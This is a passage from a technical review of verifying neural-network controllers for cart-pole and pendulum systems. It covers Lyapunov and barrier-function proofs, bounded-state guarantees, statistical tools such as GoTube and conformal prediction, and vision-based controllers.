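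Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* that the gap can produce "rough or even fake results" and a controller that fails to stabilise the plant. Li and colleagues report a related fault in two earlier methods for continuous-time systems. The controllers from those methods did not output exactly the command that holds the plant at its target, so the target was not an equilibrium and the convergence guarantees were unsound.

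The designer can fix that fault by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere, then adding the command that the equilibrium needs. For the cart-pole that command is zero, so a leftover output at the target can no longer make the cart settle two millimetres off centre.

Lu and colleagues try to remove the gap by building the conditions into V. Their V includes a term that depends on the square of the summed deviations from the target, which they say makes V zero only at the equilibrium. As printed, the term does not guarantee this. At θ = 0.1 and θ̇ = −0.1, for example, the deviations cancel and the term is zero, so the network has to supply the positive value.

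Local linear analysis can close the gap without a special network:

1. Confirm that the controller's command at the equilibrium holds the plant there.
2. Write one step as x⁺ = Ax plus a remainder, where the matrix A describes the linearised loop. For a smooth controller, the remainder is at most a constant times ‖x‖².
3. Check that every eigenvalue of A has size below 1. If so, there is a quadratic V that falls by at least a fixed multiple of ‖x‖² per step in the linearised loop. In the pendulum example, both eigenvalues are 0.9.
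4. Find a radius within which the remainder cannot cancel that fall. The remainder changes V by an amount of order ‖x‖³, so such a radius always exists.
5. Check that a sublevel set of this local V lies within the radius and contains the set in which the main proof leaves the state.

The same steps work for a ReLU controller unless a unit switches at the equilibrium. The loop then follows different matrices on different sides of the switching boundary, and a single V has to decrease under all of them.

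The last step can fail because the local set is too small. In *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, Osinenko (2026) proves local stabilisation of a cart-pole by linearisation, using exact fractions and guaranteed bounds on every remainder, but only for states within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the equilibrium. If the main proof left out a ball of radius 0.05, that ball's radius would be more than a million times too large for the local proof to cover. Osinenko describes the bounds as extremely conservative, so tighter ones should help. For the pendulum above, the local V works throughout the box.

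### Six hundred random starts

Most of the evidence for Osinenko's controller comes from simulation. The controller is a formula built from polynomials of the state, not a neural network, and it adjusts 101 coefficients of its V as it runs so that V keeps falling. It has to swing the pole up as well as balance it, using at most 12 newtons of force, with no limit on the cart's travel. After fixing the design, Osinenko drew 300 random starts, 100 of them with the pole hanging nearly straight down, and later drew another 300. All 600 runs settled within 45 seconds and passed the numerical checks that V fell.

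The tests cover starts that would be difficult to include in a proof. In 400 of the runs, the pole could start at any angle and the other variables came from wide ranges. These ranges form a box with a volume of about 400, somewhat larger than Li and colleagues' verified region. But 600 successes only show, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails from less than about 0.5% of starts drawn in the same way. Any failing starts could be anywhere in the box except within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of upright, where the local proof rules them out. In the first draw, the simulated trajectories all entered that region and stayed there at every recorded step, but a simulation with rounding errors can't prove that the exact trajectories do.

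Osinenko also tried a variant that held each command for four milliseconds instead of two. It passed all 20 starts used during development. From the next 300 starts, one run broke the condition that V must fall, although the pole still settled. In a version that adjusted continuously, one run in 200 did not settle. A controller that breaks the condition on V from one start in 300 has a 94% chance of passing 20 random starts.

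## Can bounded position and angle be proved for all time?

Yes, and some of the stabilisation proofs in the previous section already do this. In Shi and colleagues' model, every trajectory that starts in the verified region keeps the cart within 1 metre of the centre and the pole's lean within 1 radian for all time. Proving boundedness alone should be easier, because the state need only stay within the limits. But three cart-pole papers that set out to prove it each limit only the pole or only the cart. Two of them prove that a safe force exists, but not that any particular network applies it.

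### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Once the closed-loop state is in an invariant set, it stays there. If such a set contains every initial state and no forbidden state, the bounded-state property holds for all time.

Like a tolerance box, the set of states within the limits is rarely invariant, because some of those states are already moving outwards too fast to stop in time. An invariant set for the cart-pole must exclude even more states than one for a cart alone, because braking hard tips the pole outwards, and the controller must then push the cart outwards to catch it.

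A barrier function h describes an invariant set by giving each state a number. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions for a continuous closed loop. With the sign chosen so that h is positive on the safe side, they are

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state,
- h(x) < 0 for every forbidden state, and
- ḣ(x) > 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

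Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes along a trajectory. Suppose a trajectory from the initial set reached a forbidden state. Along it, h would go from at least zero to below zero, so there would be a last moment before then at which h = 0. But h is rising at that moment, so it is positive just afterwards and must pass through zero again before becoming negative. That contradicts the moment being the last, so no such trajectory exists.

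A Lyapunov function has to fall everywhere except at the equilibrium, whereas the barrier function h has to rise only on the boundary where it is zero. A barrier proof therefore does not leave out a region around the equilibrium.

Zhao and colleagues train a controller and a barrier function together, then check the three conditions with an SMT solver. In their pendulum example, the rod starts within 20° of upright, turning at no more than 20° per second. It must always stay within 30° of upright and turn at no more than 30° per second. The controller has five hidden units and the barrier function has ten. The pendulum model uses θ − θ³/6 in place of sin θ, which is accurate to about 0.0003 at 30°.

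In a discrete-time model the state can jump over the boundary, so a tool has to check the whole set rather than only its boundary. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, require a set that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and maps into itself at each step. In practice they search for a polynomial h that never decreases at any step, in the sign convention used here. This condition is stronger, but it is linear in the polynomial's unknown coefficients, which makes the search easier.

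A valid barrier function h for position must also depend on velocity. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a cart-pole controller with the obvious candidates, which use only position and angle. These are h₁ = (2.4² − x²)/2.4² for the cart and h₂ = (12² − θ²)/12² for the pole, with θ in degrees. Both are zero at the limits. If the cart is at 2.4 and moving outwards, h₁ falls below zero whatever the force, because a force changes the velocity first and the position only later. The functions can still guide training, but they cannot serve as a proof. The paper tests the resulting controllers in simulation.

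### Keeping the pole up while the cart drifts away

A perfect balancing controller can still run the cart off its track. An earlier section used the rule "accelerate the cart at 17z", where z = θ + θ̇/λ combines the pole's lean and angular velocity. On the competition's plant, z shrinks by 8.5% per reading and the pole converges to upright. Suppose the cart starts at rest in the centre and the pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians. The speed the cart gains is

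17 × 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.915 + 0.1 × 0.915² + …) = 0.034/0.085 = 0.4 metres per second.

The cart passes 0.5 metres after about 1.5 seconds, with the pole less than a thousandth of a radian from vertical. Nothing slows the cart down, because the rule does not use its position or velocity. Neither quantity appears in the pole's equation, so an upright pole is equally balanced whether the cart is at rest or moving at constant speed.

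Some cart-pole tasks require the cart to keep moving, so its position can't stay bounded. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the controller has to drive the cart to the right at a speed of 0.1 while keeping the pole's lean within 0.15 radians, and it earns more the further the cart travels. In other tasks, leaving the cart's position out of the definition of safety is a mistake. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) compares methods that block unsafe pushes during training, and it defines safety by the pole alone. The simulator also ended runs when the cart went too far, and one of the methods performed poorly as a result.

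A bounded state also need not converge. Zhao and colleagues verified a controller that keeps a car within 5 units of a path, but in simulation the car settled far from the path. A version of the controller with a larger safety margin still left the car more than half a unit away. The car settled close to the path only after they added training terms that favour convergence.

### A proof for given networks

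Controllers that can only push left or right cannot bring a cart-pole to rest, but they can keep it within limits. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) proves that the pole stays within 12° for all time under networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it removes the limit on the cart's position. The task is CartPole-v1 with its usual starting box, and each network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units.

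Their method computes enclosures X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where each one contains every state that the loop can reach in one step from the one before. It stops at the first k for which

X_k ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ X_(k−1).

The union on the right is then invariant. A state in X_i with i below k − 1 moves to X_(i+1), which is one of the sets in the union. A state in X_(k−1) moves to X_k, which the union contains. If no enclosure up to X_k includes a forbidden state, the loop never reaches one.

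The method succeeds only if the enclosures eventually stop adding new states, which depends on their shape. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed for every network. Bacci and colleagues explain a similar failure in a problem where one car follows another. Octagons tracked the gap between the cars well, but both cars kept moving forwards, so every enclosure contained new positions. For the cart-pole, they used octagons over only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which leave the cart's position and velocity unconstrained.

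With steps of 0.02 seconds, the method found a proof for three of six networks, in 174 seconds on average. The enclosures added no new states after an average of 100 steps, or two simulated seconds. With steps of 0.001 seconds, it found a proof for four of the six, in 67 seconds on average. It found no proof for the other networks within 300 seconds, but they may still be safe.

Strictly, the proof holds only until the cart has drifted or sped up so much that some ReLU unit exceeds M, a constant in the unit's encoding that must be larger than any value the unit can take. Bacci and colleagues write that M puts no limit on the state, but the networks take the cart's position as an input, so a unit that responds to position can take any value if the cart can be anywhere.

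### Two recent safe sets

Other researchers leave the controller open and ask whether some permitted force can keep the state in a set. A function that proves this is called a control barrier function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that wherever h ≥ 0,

max over u of ḣ(x, u) + h(x) ≥ 0,

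where u is the force. Under the best force, h may fall, but no faster than e^(−t), so it never gets below zero.

The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre, with forces of up to 10 newtons. The barrier function is a network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. The verifier uses bound propagation and splitting, as α,β-CROWN does. Verifying the cart-pole took about 36 minutes on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory and involved just over three million regions.

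This proof keeps the cart within 2 metres only while the pole's lean, its angular velocity and the cart's speed stay within fixed limits, and it does not guarantee that they will. Vertovec and colleagues check the condition in a box where the lean is at most 30°, the angular velocity at most 2 radians per second and the cart's speed at most 3 metres per second. They require h to be negative where the cart is more than 2 metres out, but not at the other edges of the box. If h is positive at a lean of 30°, a pole that is still tipping can leave the box there, and nobody has checked the condition beyond it.

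Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, limit the pole instead. They require θ² + θ̇² ≤ (π/4)², which allows a lean of up to 45° when the pole is at rest, with forces of up to 30 newtons on a two-kilogram cart. Their program found

h = 12.0 + 7.3θ + 1.3θ̇ − 29.9θ² − 5.1θθ̇ − 35.0θ̇²

after about 12 minutes on a laptop, including training. For this h they prove that from every state with h ≥ 0, some permitted force leads to another state with h ≥ 0 at the next step.

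The set where h ≥ 0 is an ellipse that covers about 63% of the permitted disc. It extends to about 44° on one side of vertical but only 30° on the other. The plant is symmetric, so the asymmetry comes from the training, and the mirror image would work equally well. The function h does not depend on the cart's position or velocity, so the cart may drift without limit.

| | What stays bounded | What the proof covers | Force | Plant's motion | Time |
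|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and colleagues | lean within 12° | given networks | 10 N left or right | Euler steps of 0.02 s | 174 s on average, for 3 of 6 |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | θ² + θ̇² ≤ (π/4)² | existence of a safe force | up to 30 N | Euler steps of 0.01 s | about 12 min with training |
| Vertovec and colleagues | cart within 2 m, while the rest stays in the box | existence of a safe force | up to 10 N | continuous | about 36 min |

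### From a safe force to a safe controller

Even in a state where a safe force exists, a network can fail by choosing a different force. Shakhesi and colleagues trained a network controller alongside h but left it out of the verification, because making it valid in every state would have taken far more training samples and checking it would have been slower. Their verifier instead finds a good force for the middle of each small region and checks that the same force works throughout the region.

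Engineers can still use such a proof with an unverified network by adding a filter. At each reading, Shakhesi and colleagues' filter looks among the permitted forces that keep the next state in the set for the one closest to the network's command. The guarantee then covers the network and the filter together. The filter must finish its calculation within the control interval.

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler filter, called a shield. They approximate a pendulum network with the linear rule −12.05θ − 5.87θ̇, find an invariant set for that rule, and let the network act as long as the next state stays in the set; otherwise the linear rule takes over. They point out that the proof about the rule does not carry over to the network, because the network may behave differently in some states. In their simulations of the pendulum, which had to stay within 90° of upright, the shield never had to intervene.

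Proofs about the same fixed controller can also be combined. If one proof shows that the controller keeps the state in a set C, and another shows that it makes every state in a set L converge without leaving L, then every trajectory that starts in both sets stays in both and converges. Two proofs that each show only that some suitable controller exists can't be combined this way, because the force that keeps the cart within its bounds may make the pole fall.

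### Fitting a Lyapunov region inside the limits

A Lyapunov function V can prove both boundedness and convergence. If the sublevel set {V ≤ c} contains no forbidden state, every trajectory that starts in it stays within the limits and converges. An engineer who already has V only needs to choose c small enough to exclude the forbidden states.

For the pendulum in the previous section, V = 8θ² + 2θω + ω², and the largest lean in {V ≤ 3.5} is √(3.5/7) = 0.71 radians, or about 41°. To keep the lean within 30°, the bound on V has to fall from 3.5 to 7 × 0.524² = 1.92. The smaller ellipse has 55% of the original area, and the proof that V decreases needs no change.

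The loss can be much greater when V has the wrong shape. In *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Jaffar (2026) computes an elliptical region for a linear quadratic regulator with no force limit. The region reaches 2.24 metres in cart position and 1.44 radians in pole angle. Shrinking it until the angle stays within CartPole's 12° limit reduces every dimension to about 15% of its original size. The region then reaches only 0.33 metres in position, although the track allows 2.4.

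A combined Lyapunov-barrier function takes the limits into account during the search. For a discrete-time loop x⁺ = F(x), it is a continuous function W with

- W(0) = 0 and W(x) > 0 for every other state,
- W(F(x)) < W(x) for every state except the equilibrium with W(x) ≤ 1, and
- W(x) > 1 for every forbidden state.

If the system starts with W ≤ 1, W falls at every step, so it never exceeds 1 and the state never reaches a forbidden region. If the set {W ≤ 1} is also bounded, the usual Lyapunov argument gives convergence. Training against all three conditions can stretch the set towards the ends of the track while keeping its range of angles narrow. Each condition is an inequality over a region of states, the form in which Li and colleagues check both Lyapunov and barrier conditions with α,β-CROWN.

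### Returning to the initial set

A fixed-horizon proof can also extend to all time. Let I be the initial set and T a whole number of control intervals. Suppose a tool has proved that every trajectory from I stays within the limits up to time T and is back inside I at time T. The same proof then applies from T to 2T, and to every later interval of length T, so the state stays within the limits for all time.

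The argument holds only if the plant's equations do not change over time and the controller has no memory. If each command takes effect one interval late, the pending command becomes part of the state and must also return to its initial range.

The competition's cart-pole nearly meets these conditions. Ten seconds is exactly 500 readings, and the formula bounds x, θ and θ̇ within ±0.001 at the end, well inside their starting ranges. But it does not bound the cart's velocity, which starts within ±0.05, so the cart could pass through the centre at the tenth second too fast to count as a permitted start.

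A tool that propagates sets has already computed a range for the velocity, so it only has to compare that range with ±0.05. Even without the range, the velocity is within these limits because the formula's other conditions keep it below 0.01 metres per second throughout the window, as explained in an earlier section.

Every trajectory is therefore back inside the initial set at each reading from 8 to 10 seconds, and the proof can restart from any of those readings. Restarting once shows that the state is within tolerance from 16 to 20 seconds, and further restarts cover 24 to 30, 32 to 40, 40 to 50 and so on. These windows leave no gaps after 32 seconds, so the cart and pole stay within tolerance from then on if the competition's formula is true for the whole initial set.

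The same reasoning extends CORA's ten-second proof for the smaller initial set, where the velocities start within ±0.02, to all time. This holds for the benchmark's equations, provided that the 0.02-second "latency" is the interval between readings and not a delay. Before 32 seconds, the reachable sets from the first run also bound the state in the gaps between windows.

Proving boundedness alone might need a shorter run. If the distances shrink at the slowest rate that meets the benchmark's deadline, the true reachable set is about a tenth of its original width after four seconds. A tool could then stop after 200 readings, without reaching the target of ±0.001, and still show that the state has returned to the initial set, even with an enclosure several times too wide.

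### Swinging the pole up from below

These proofs all assume that the pole starts near upright. Jaffar's proof covers a pole that starts hanging down, but the controller is hand-designed instead of a neural network. The controller swings the pole up by adding energy, then switches to the linear quadratic regulator.

The swing-up phase uses the function

V = ½E² + ½μẋ²

where E is the difference between the pole's energy and the energy it would have at rest upright, and μ is a positive constant. The force is chosen so that V never rises. Without the second term, the pole still swings up but the cart keeps whatever speed it has gained, as in the drifting example above. With it, the cart slows to rest.

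The same function limits the cart's travel. V never exceeds its initial value, so if the cart starts at rest, its speed never exceeds |E₀|/√μ, where E₀ is the initial value of E. For Jaffar's cart-pole this limit is 0.981 metres per second. In simulation the handover came after about 12 seconds, and multiplying that time by the speed limit gives a bound of 11.77 metres. The simulated cart stayed within about 0.4 metres. The bound is loose because it assumes the cart travels at top speed in one direction the whole time.

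The bound of 11.77 metres is too loose to complete the proof. The regulator's region reaches only 2.24 metres from the centre, so the bound does not guarantee that the cart is inside that region at the handover, and the swing-up law does not bring the cart back to the centre. Jaffar therefore checks the handover on the simulated trajectory, where the state is well inside the region. That check covers only the simulated start, and the bound also relies on the handover time from the simulation. Jaffar suggests an extra force that pushes the cart away from the ends of the track, but leaves to future work how to add it without losing the proof that V never rises.

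## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are uncertain or the controller sees only images?

Most of the proofs so far need exact equations for the plant and a controller that reads the exact state. Without these, engineers can still obtain weaker guarantees. Some hold only with a stated probability, and others cover every initial state but only for a model of the camera. Statistical methods can also help when the equations are exact but the proof fails. In 2024 the statistical tool GoTube passed the competition's cart-pole benchmark over the full initial set, which no deterministic tool has done.

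### What a percentage can mean

A percentage can weaken a guarantee. A controller that succeeds from 99% of starting states fails from the other 1%, so if the cart always starts in one of those states, the controller always fails.

The statement "With 99% confidence, the controller succeeds from every start" allows no bad starts. The remaining 1% is the chance that the method went wrong because it drew an unrepresentative sample. The statement may then be false, and the output would not show it. GoTube is meant to give this kind of guarantee, while conformal prediction, described below, gives a guarantee about a share of runs.

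### How GoTube builds its enclosure

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, describe the original algorithm. It starts from a ball of initial states and computes another ball for each of a list of later times. Together these balls form a tube around the trajectory that starts at the centre. For each time, GoTube does the following:

1. It draws random points on the surface of the initial ball and simulates the closed loop from each of them and from the centre.
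2. It finds the largest distance m̄ between a simulated state and the centre's trajectory at that time.
3. It sets the radius of the new ball to µm̄, where µ is a safety factor above 1, such as 1.1.
4. It calculates how likely this radius is to be large enough. If the probability is below the chosen confidence, it draws more points.

Points on the surface of the set of initial states are enough because trajectories of a smooth closed loop vary continuously with the initial state and never merge. The states that began on the surface therefore continue to enclose those that began inside. This argument does not hold for a controller that switches abruptly between two forces.

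The fourth step relies on caps. A cap is a patch of the initial surface around a simulated start, small enough that no start within it should end up further than µm̄ from the centre's trajectory. Its radius r solves

λr + Δr² = µm̄ − d

where d is the simulated start's own distance from the centre's trajectory and λ measures how much the motion stretches small differences near that start. Δ limits how quickly the stretching changes from place to place. GoTube estimates Δ from the samples, so the cap is valid only with a certain probability. For 90% confidence, the algorithm needs a 95% chance that some cap covers the worst start and a 95% chance that the cap is valid, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

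Suppose the initial ball has a radius of 0.1 in four dimensions, and by the eighth second the closed loop has shrunk distances about 200-fold, so that m̄ = 0.0005 and λ = 0.005. If Δ = 0.01 and µ = 1.1, the smallest cap has a radius of about 0.01. If every cap were that small, GoTube would need roughly 15,000 samples. Raising µ to 1.5 enlarges the smallest cap to about 0.046 and cuts the samples needed to about 150, but it also increases the radius of the bounding ball at the eighth second from 0.00055 to 0.00075.

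GoTube calculates each ball in the tube from simulated distances, not from the previous ball, so over-approximation does not carry over from one time step to the next as it does in a deterministic tool's enclosure. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to enclose the states an expert controller visits, gives this as the reason such tubes stay stable over long horizons.

Gruenbacher and colleagues note that the number of samples needed can grow very large when the designer asks for a very tight tube or very high confidence, and that it also depends on the number of state variables. The simulations use ordinary numerical integration, so the stated confidence does not cover integration errors.

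They tested the first version on CartPole-v1 with two recurrent controllers, networks whose internal state changes continuously. GoTube bounded both closed-loop systems for 10 seconds at 95% confidence. LRT-NG, the best deterministic tool in the comparison, produced bounds for one second with one controller and 0.35 seconds with the other, but its bounds blew up over 10 seconds.

### The 90% in the cart-pole result

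The Vienna company DatenVorsprung entered the 2024 competition with GoTube v2.0, which also handles ordinary feed-forward controllers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that it passed the cart-pole benchmark over the full initial set in 39.9 seconds at 90% confidence.

The 90% describes GoTube's sampling. If someone repeated the analysis many times with fresh random points, the computed ball would be large enough in at least 90% of the repetitions. This does not mean that one start in ten fails. Nor is 90% the chance that the pole stays up, because the benchmark contains no randomness and each start either satisfies the formula or does not.

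Even this needs two qualifications. The published theorem for the original algorithm covers a single time, whereas the formula applies throughout the window from 8 to 10 seconds, which contains 101 readings. The theorem gives no figure for the whole window. If errors at different readings were independent, 90% at each would guarantee almost nothing about the window, though they are in fact closely related because GoTube reuses the same samples. The theorem also compares the ball with the largest distance among a finite number of starts, not among the infinitely many in the initial set.

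GoTube's pass is evidence that the cart-pole property is true but hard to prove. The deterministic tools' results are consistent with this, since CROWN-Reach and NNV returned "unknown" and CORA proved the property for a smaller set.

GoTube's other results in 2024 support that reading. Of the 16 properties it reported as "verified", sound tools proved 14 and contradicted none. The two they did not prove were for the cart-pole and a spacecraft docking problem, for which GoTube itself had to halve the radius of the initial set.

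A higher confidence might not have widened the tube much. For one of the 2022 CartPole controllers, going from 90% to 99% less than doubled the tube's volume, which is a very small change in width in a space with many dimensions. GoTube's developers recommend starting with low confidence and raising it only if the property passes, since a property that fails at low confidence will not pass at a higher one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive but warn that it may not be fair to compare them with those of the sound tools.

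### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of past runs to bound the result of the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for controllers. Each run gets a score R, with higher scores for worse runs. Given K past scores and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound C is the p-th smallest score, where

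p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If all the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the next run's score is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it is among the p smallest with probability at least p/(K + 1).

Applying this to a temporal formula requires a score for how badly a run violates it. Verification researchers use robustness, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the run violates it. The score is the robustness with its sign reversed. For the competition's cart-pole formula, the robustness is 0.001 minus the largest value that |x|, |θ| or |θ̇| takes between 8 and 10 seconds, so a run whose largest value is 0.0007 has a robustness of 0.0003 and a score of −0.0003. If C is zero or less, the next run satisfies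 the formula with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the engineer simulates 999 runs from random starts and chooses δ = 5%. Then C is the 950th smallest score, and up to 49 runs may violate the formula and the claim still holds. If all 999 runs satisfy it, the engineer can lower δ to 0.1%. With fewer than 999 runs, the rule gives no finite bound for δ = 0.1%.

The probability refers to the whole procedure, including the random choice of the 999 runs. For one particular set of runs, the share of future scores below C may differ from 95%, typically by less than 1.5 percentage points. If all 999 runs succeed, we can also say with 95% confidence that the controller succeeds in at least 99.7% of runs.

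The assumption about the distribution matters most in practice. Suppose a controller fails whenever all four starting values are in the top tenth of their ranges. That corner makes up 0.01% of the box, so 999 uniformly drawn starts would miss it about 90% of the time. The conformal guarantee would still be correct, because a future uniform start would also almost certainly miss the corner. But if an operator always started the system in that corner, with the cart at the right end of its range and the pole leaning and moving to the right, the controller would fail every time.

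In return, the method needs no equations. The runs can come from a physical cart-pole with unknown friction, a noisy sensor and occasional knocks, as long as future runs happen under the same conditions. If the track wears and its friction changes, the engineer has to collect new runs.

### From the state to a picture

A controller that works from camera images adds a step to the loop:

next state = f(x, C(P(x)))

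where x is the state, P turns it into a picture, C is the network that turns the picture into a command, and f is the plant. To verify this loop, a tool has to bound all three functions. For a real camera, nobody can write down P.

A single picture shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their velocities. Without friction, a network that receives only the current picture and responds continuously cannot stabilise the pole, however accurate the picture is. This is because any trajectory played backwards is also a possible trajectory, so for every trajectory that settles at upright, another starts almost there and moves away. A controller needs velocity measurements or several pictures in a row to bring the pole to rest, although it may hold the pole within limits for a while without them.

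Image size is a further difficulty, because a colour image of 100 × 100 pixels gives the network 30,000 inputs instead of four. If the pole is 40 pixels long, an uncertainty of 5° in its angle moves the tip by about 3.5 pixels, and many pixels may then show either the pole or the background. A tool that treats those pixels as independent faces the dependency problem again, now with thousands of variables, and has to allow impossible images, such as one with two poles or none.

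#### Moving pieces of an image

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes each camera image as the result of sliding and rotating pieces of the scene, such as the cart and the pole, instead of using a learned model of the camera. The cart's position sets the amount of sliding, and the pole's angle sets the rotation. An existing tool called DeepG then computes upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value that are linear in these amounts, so the bounds preserve how pixel values depend on the state.

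The pieces next have to be combined into one image. Each piece has a mask α, which is 1 where the piece covers a pixel, 0 where it does not, and in between at its edges. The final colour is

α × (colour of the piece) + (1 − α) × (colour behind it).

This formula multiplies uncertain quantities, so the method bounds the products with CROWN, the bound-propagation technique from the competition tool CROWN-Reach. It then passes the image bounds through the controller and the plant to get the next set of states.

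Estornell and colleagues tested networks that take colour images of 25 × 25, 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 pixels as input, on Gym's CartPole, Pendulum and a two-link arm. They report useful reachable sets "several timesteps into the future". They judged tightness by the gap between each bound and the nearest sampled state. The gap widened with time and tended to be larger for larger images. Image size may not be the only cause of the larger gaps, because they trained a separate controller for each size, and the controllers for large images may behave less regularly.

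Bounding one set of 100 × 100 images took 17 seconds for CartPole and 4 seconds for Pendulum. At that rate, bounding the images alone for 500 CartPole readings would take 2.4 hours, and the time rises as the set of states widens. The looseness of the bounds is probably a bigger obstacle, since a full run has far more than several steps.

The enclosure is sound for the images that the sliding and rotating pieces produce. Real camera images also contain shadows, blur and changes in lighting, and Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would require further guarantees.

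#### Learning to draw the picture

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a world model, to draw the camera's picture from the state. Earlier researchers used image generators that also take random numbers as input, which makes their pictures more varied. A verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers, so the set of possible pictures becomes much larger than the set the camera produces. Geng and colleagues remove the random input. During training, they also penalise any difference between the controller's commands for the drawn picture and for the original.

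The images are 96 × 96 pixels in greyscale, and the horizon is 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for CartPole and one second for Pendulum. The CartPole pole starts with a lean of between 3.4° and 6.9° and must not exceed 12°. This is a modest requirement, because under Gym's equations a pole starting at rest at 3.4° would reach only about 9° in that time with no control, although the steeper starts do need a working controller. The Pendulum angle must fall to 0.15 radians or less at some point but need not stay there.

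Geng and colleagues measure tightness by the width of the computed range of robustness, averaged over ten small boxes of starting states. For CartPole, the width was 0.014 with their world model and 0.963 with an image generator that takes random input. If these figures are in radians, the generator's range is more than four times the 12° limit, which is too wide to prove much. For Pendulum, the world model reduced the width by less, from 1.533 to 0.793.

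Most of the remaining looseness comes from the images and the controller's response to them, which accounted for 96% of it in the largest CartPole boxes and 36% in the smallest. Splitting the initial set therefore helps, but the choice of variable matters. The cart's velocity does not appear in the image and hardly affects whether the pole stays within its limit, so a rule based only on the property almost never splits along it. But the velocity affects where the cart appears in later images, and so changes the controller's commands. Geng and colleagues halve a box along each variable, simulate from the centre of each half, and split along the variable for which the commands differ most.

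With this rule, their program proved either safety or a violation for about 92% of the four-dimensional CartPole initial set in 800 seconds, compared with 78% when it split every variable each time and 37% with the property-based rule. For Pendulum, it did so for about 96% of the initial set in 400 seconds. These percentages include starts with proven violations, so they are not the shares of safe starts.

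| | Moving pieces of an image | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | colour, up to 100 × 100 | grey, 96 × 96 |
| Horizon | several steps | 20 steps |
| Time for CartPole | 17 s for one step's largest images | 0.7 s for all 20 steps from one small box |
| Sound for | the loop with the modelled pictures | the loop with the network's pictures |

Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the world model. They tested the model's accuracy from 20 starts. On average, trajectories with drawn pictures differed from those with original pictures by 0.8% of the state's range for CartPole and 0.08% for Pendulum. The CartPole equations in their appendix measure the pole's angle from the hanging position, while the property measures it from upright, so the equations make gravity pull a leaning pole back towards zero. The paper says that the plant follows Gym,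 so the error is probably only in the appendix.

Geng and colleagues suggest bounding the difference between the two loops statistically, which conformal prediction could do. Suppose a proof shows that the pole never leans more than 11° in the loop with the world model. An engineer then runs both loops from many random starts and scores each run by the largest difference in angle. If the resulting bound C is 0.5° at δ = 1%, the pole stays within 11.5° in a new run with the original camera with probability at least 99%. The combined guarantee applies to the loop with the original camera, but it no longer covers every start.

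### Errors in the state and random knocks

Many controllers act on a state estimate that a separate program computes from sensor data, rather than directly on images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models this estimate as x + e, where x is the true state and e is an error that stays within known limits but is otherwise as harmful as possible at every moment. For each starting state, the method computes the smallest safety margin that such errors can cause. If the margin is positive, that starting state is safe under every permitted sequence of errors.

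For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues first bound all the commands the network could give for any permitted estimate, then assume the worst command in that range. This keeps the result sound but makes it more conservative. They apply the method to a taxiing aircraft and a rover. The guarantee applies only while the estimation error e stays within its assumed limits, and if those limits come from testing a learned estimator, a larger error may still occur in use.

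The simple pole-balancing rule from earlier sections shows how much such errors matter. It commands an acceleration of 17z, where z combines the pole's lean and angular velocity. With an error e in z, one reading gives

z⁺ = 1.115z − 0.2(z + e) = 0.915z − 0.2e.

A constant error pushes z to about 2.4 times the error (0.2/0.085). To keep z within the competition's tolerance of 0.001, the error must therefore be below about 0.0004 radians. Rotating a 40-pixel pole by that angle moves its tip by about a sixtieth of a pixel, so a controller that relies on such images would have great difficulty meeting the specification.

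If random disturbances have no upper limit, the region of attraction becomes the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target with at least a given probability, which depends on the time horizon. Suppose every 0.02 seconds there is a one-in-a-million chance of a knock from which no controller could recover. The pole has a 99.95% chance of avoiding such a knock over ten seconds, but only about a 1% chance over a day. A proof for all time is then impossible unless the designer can put an upper limit on the knocks.
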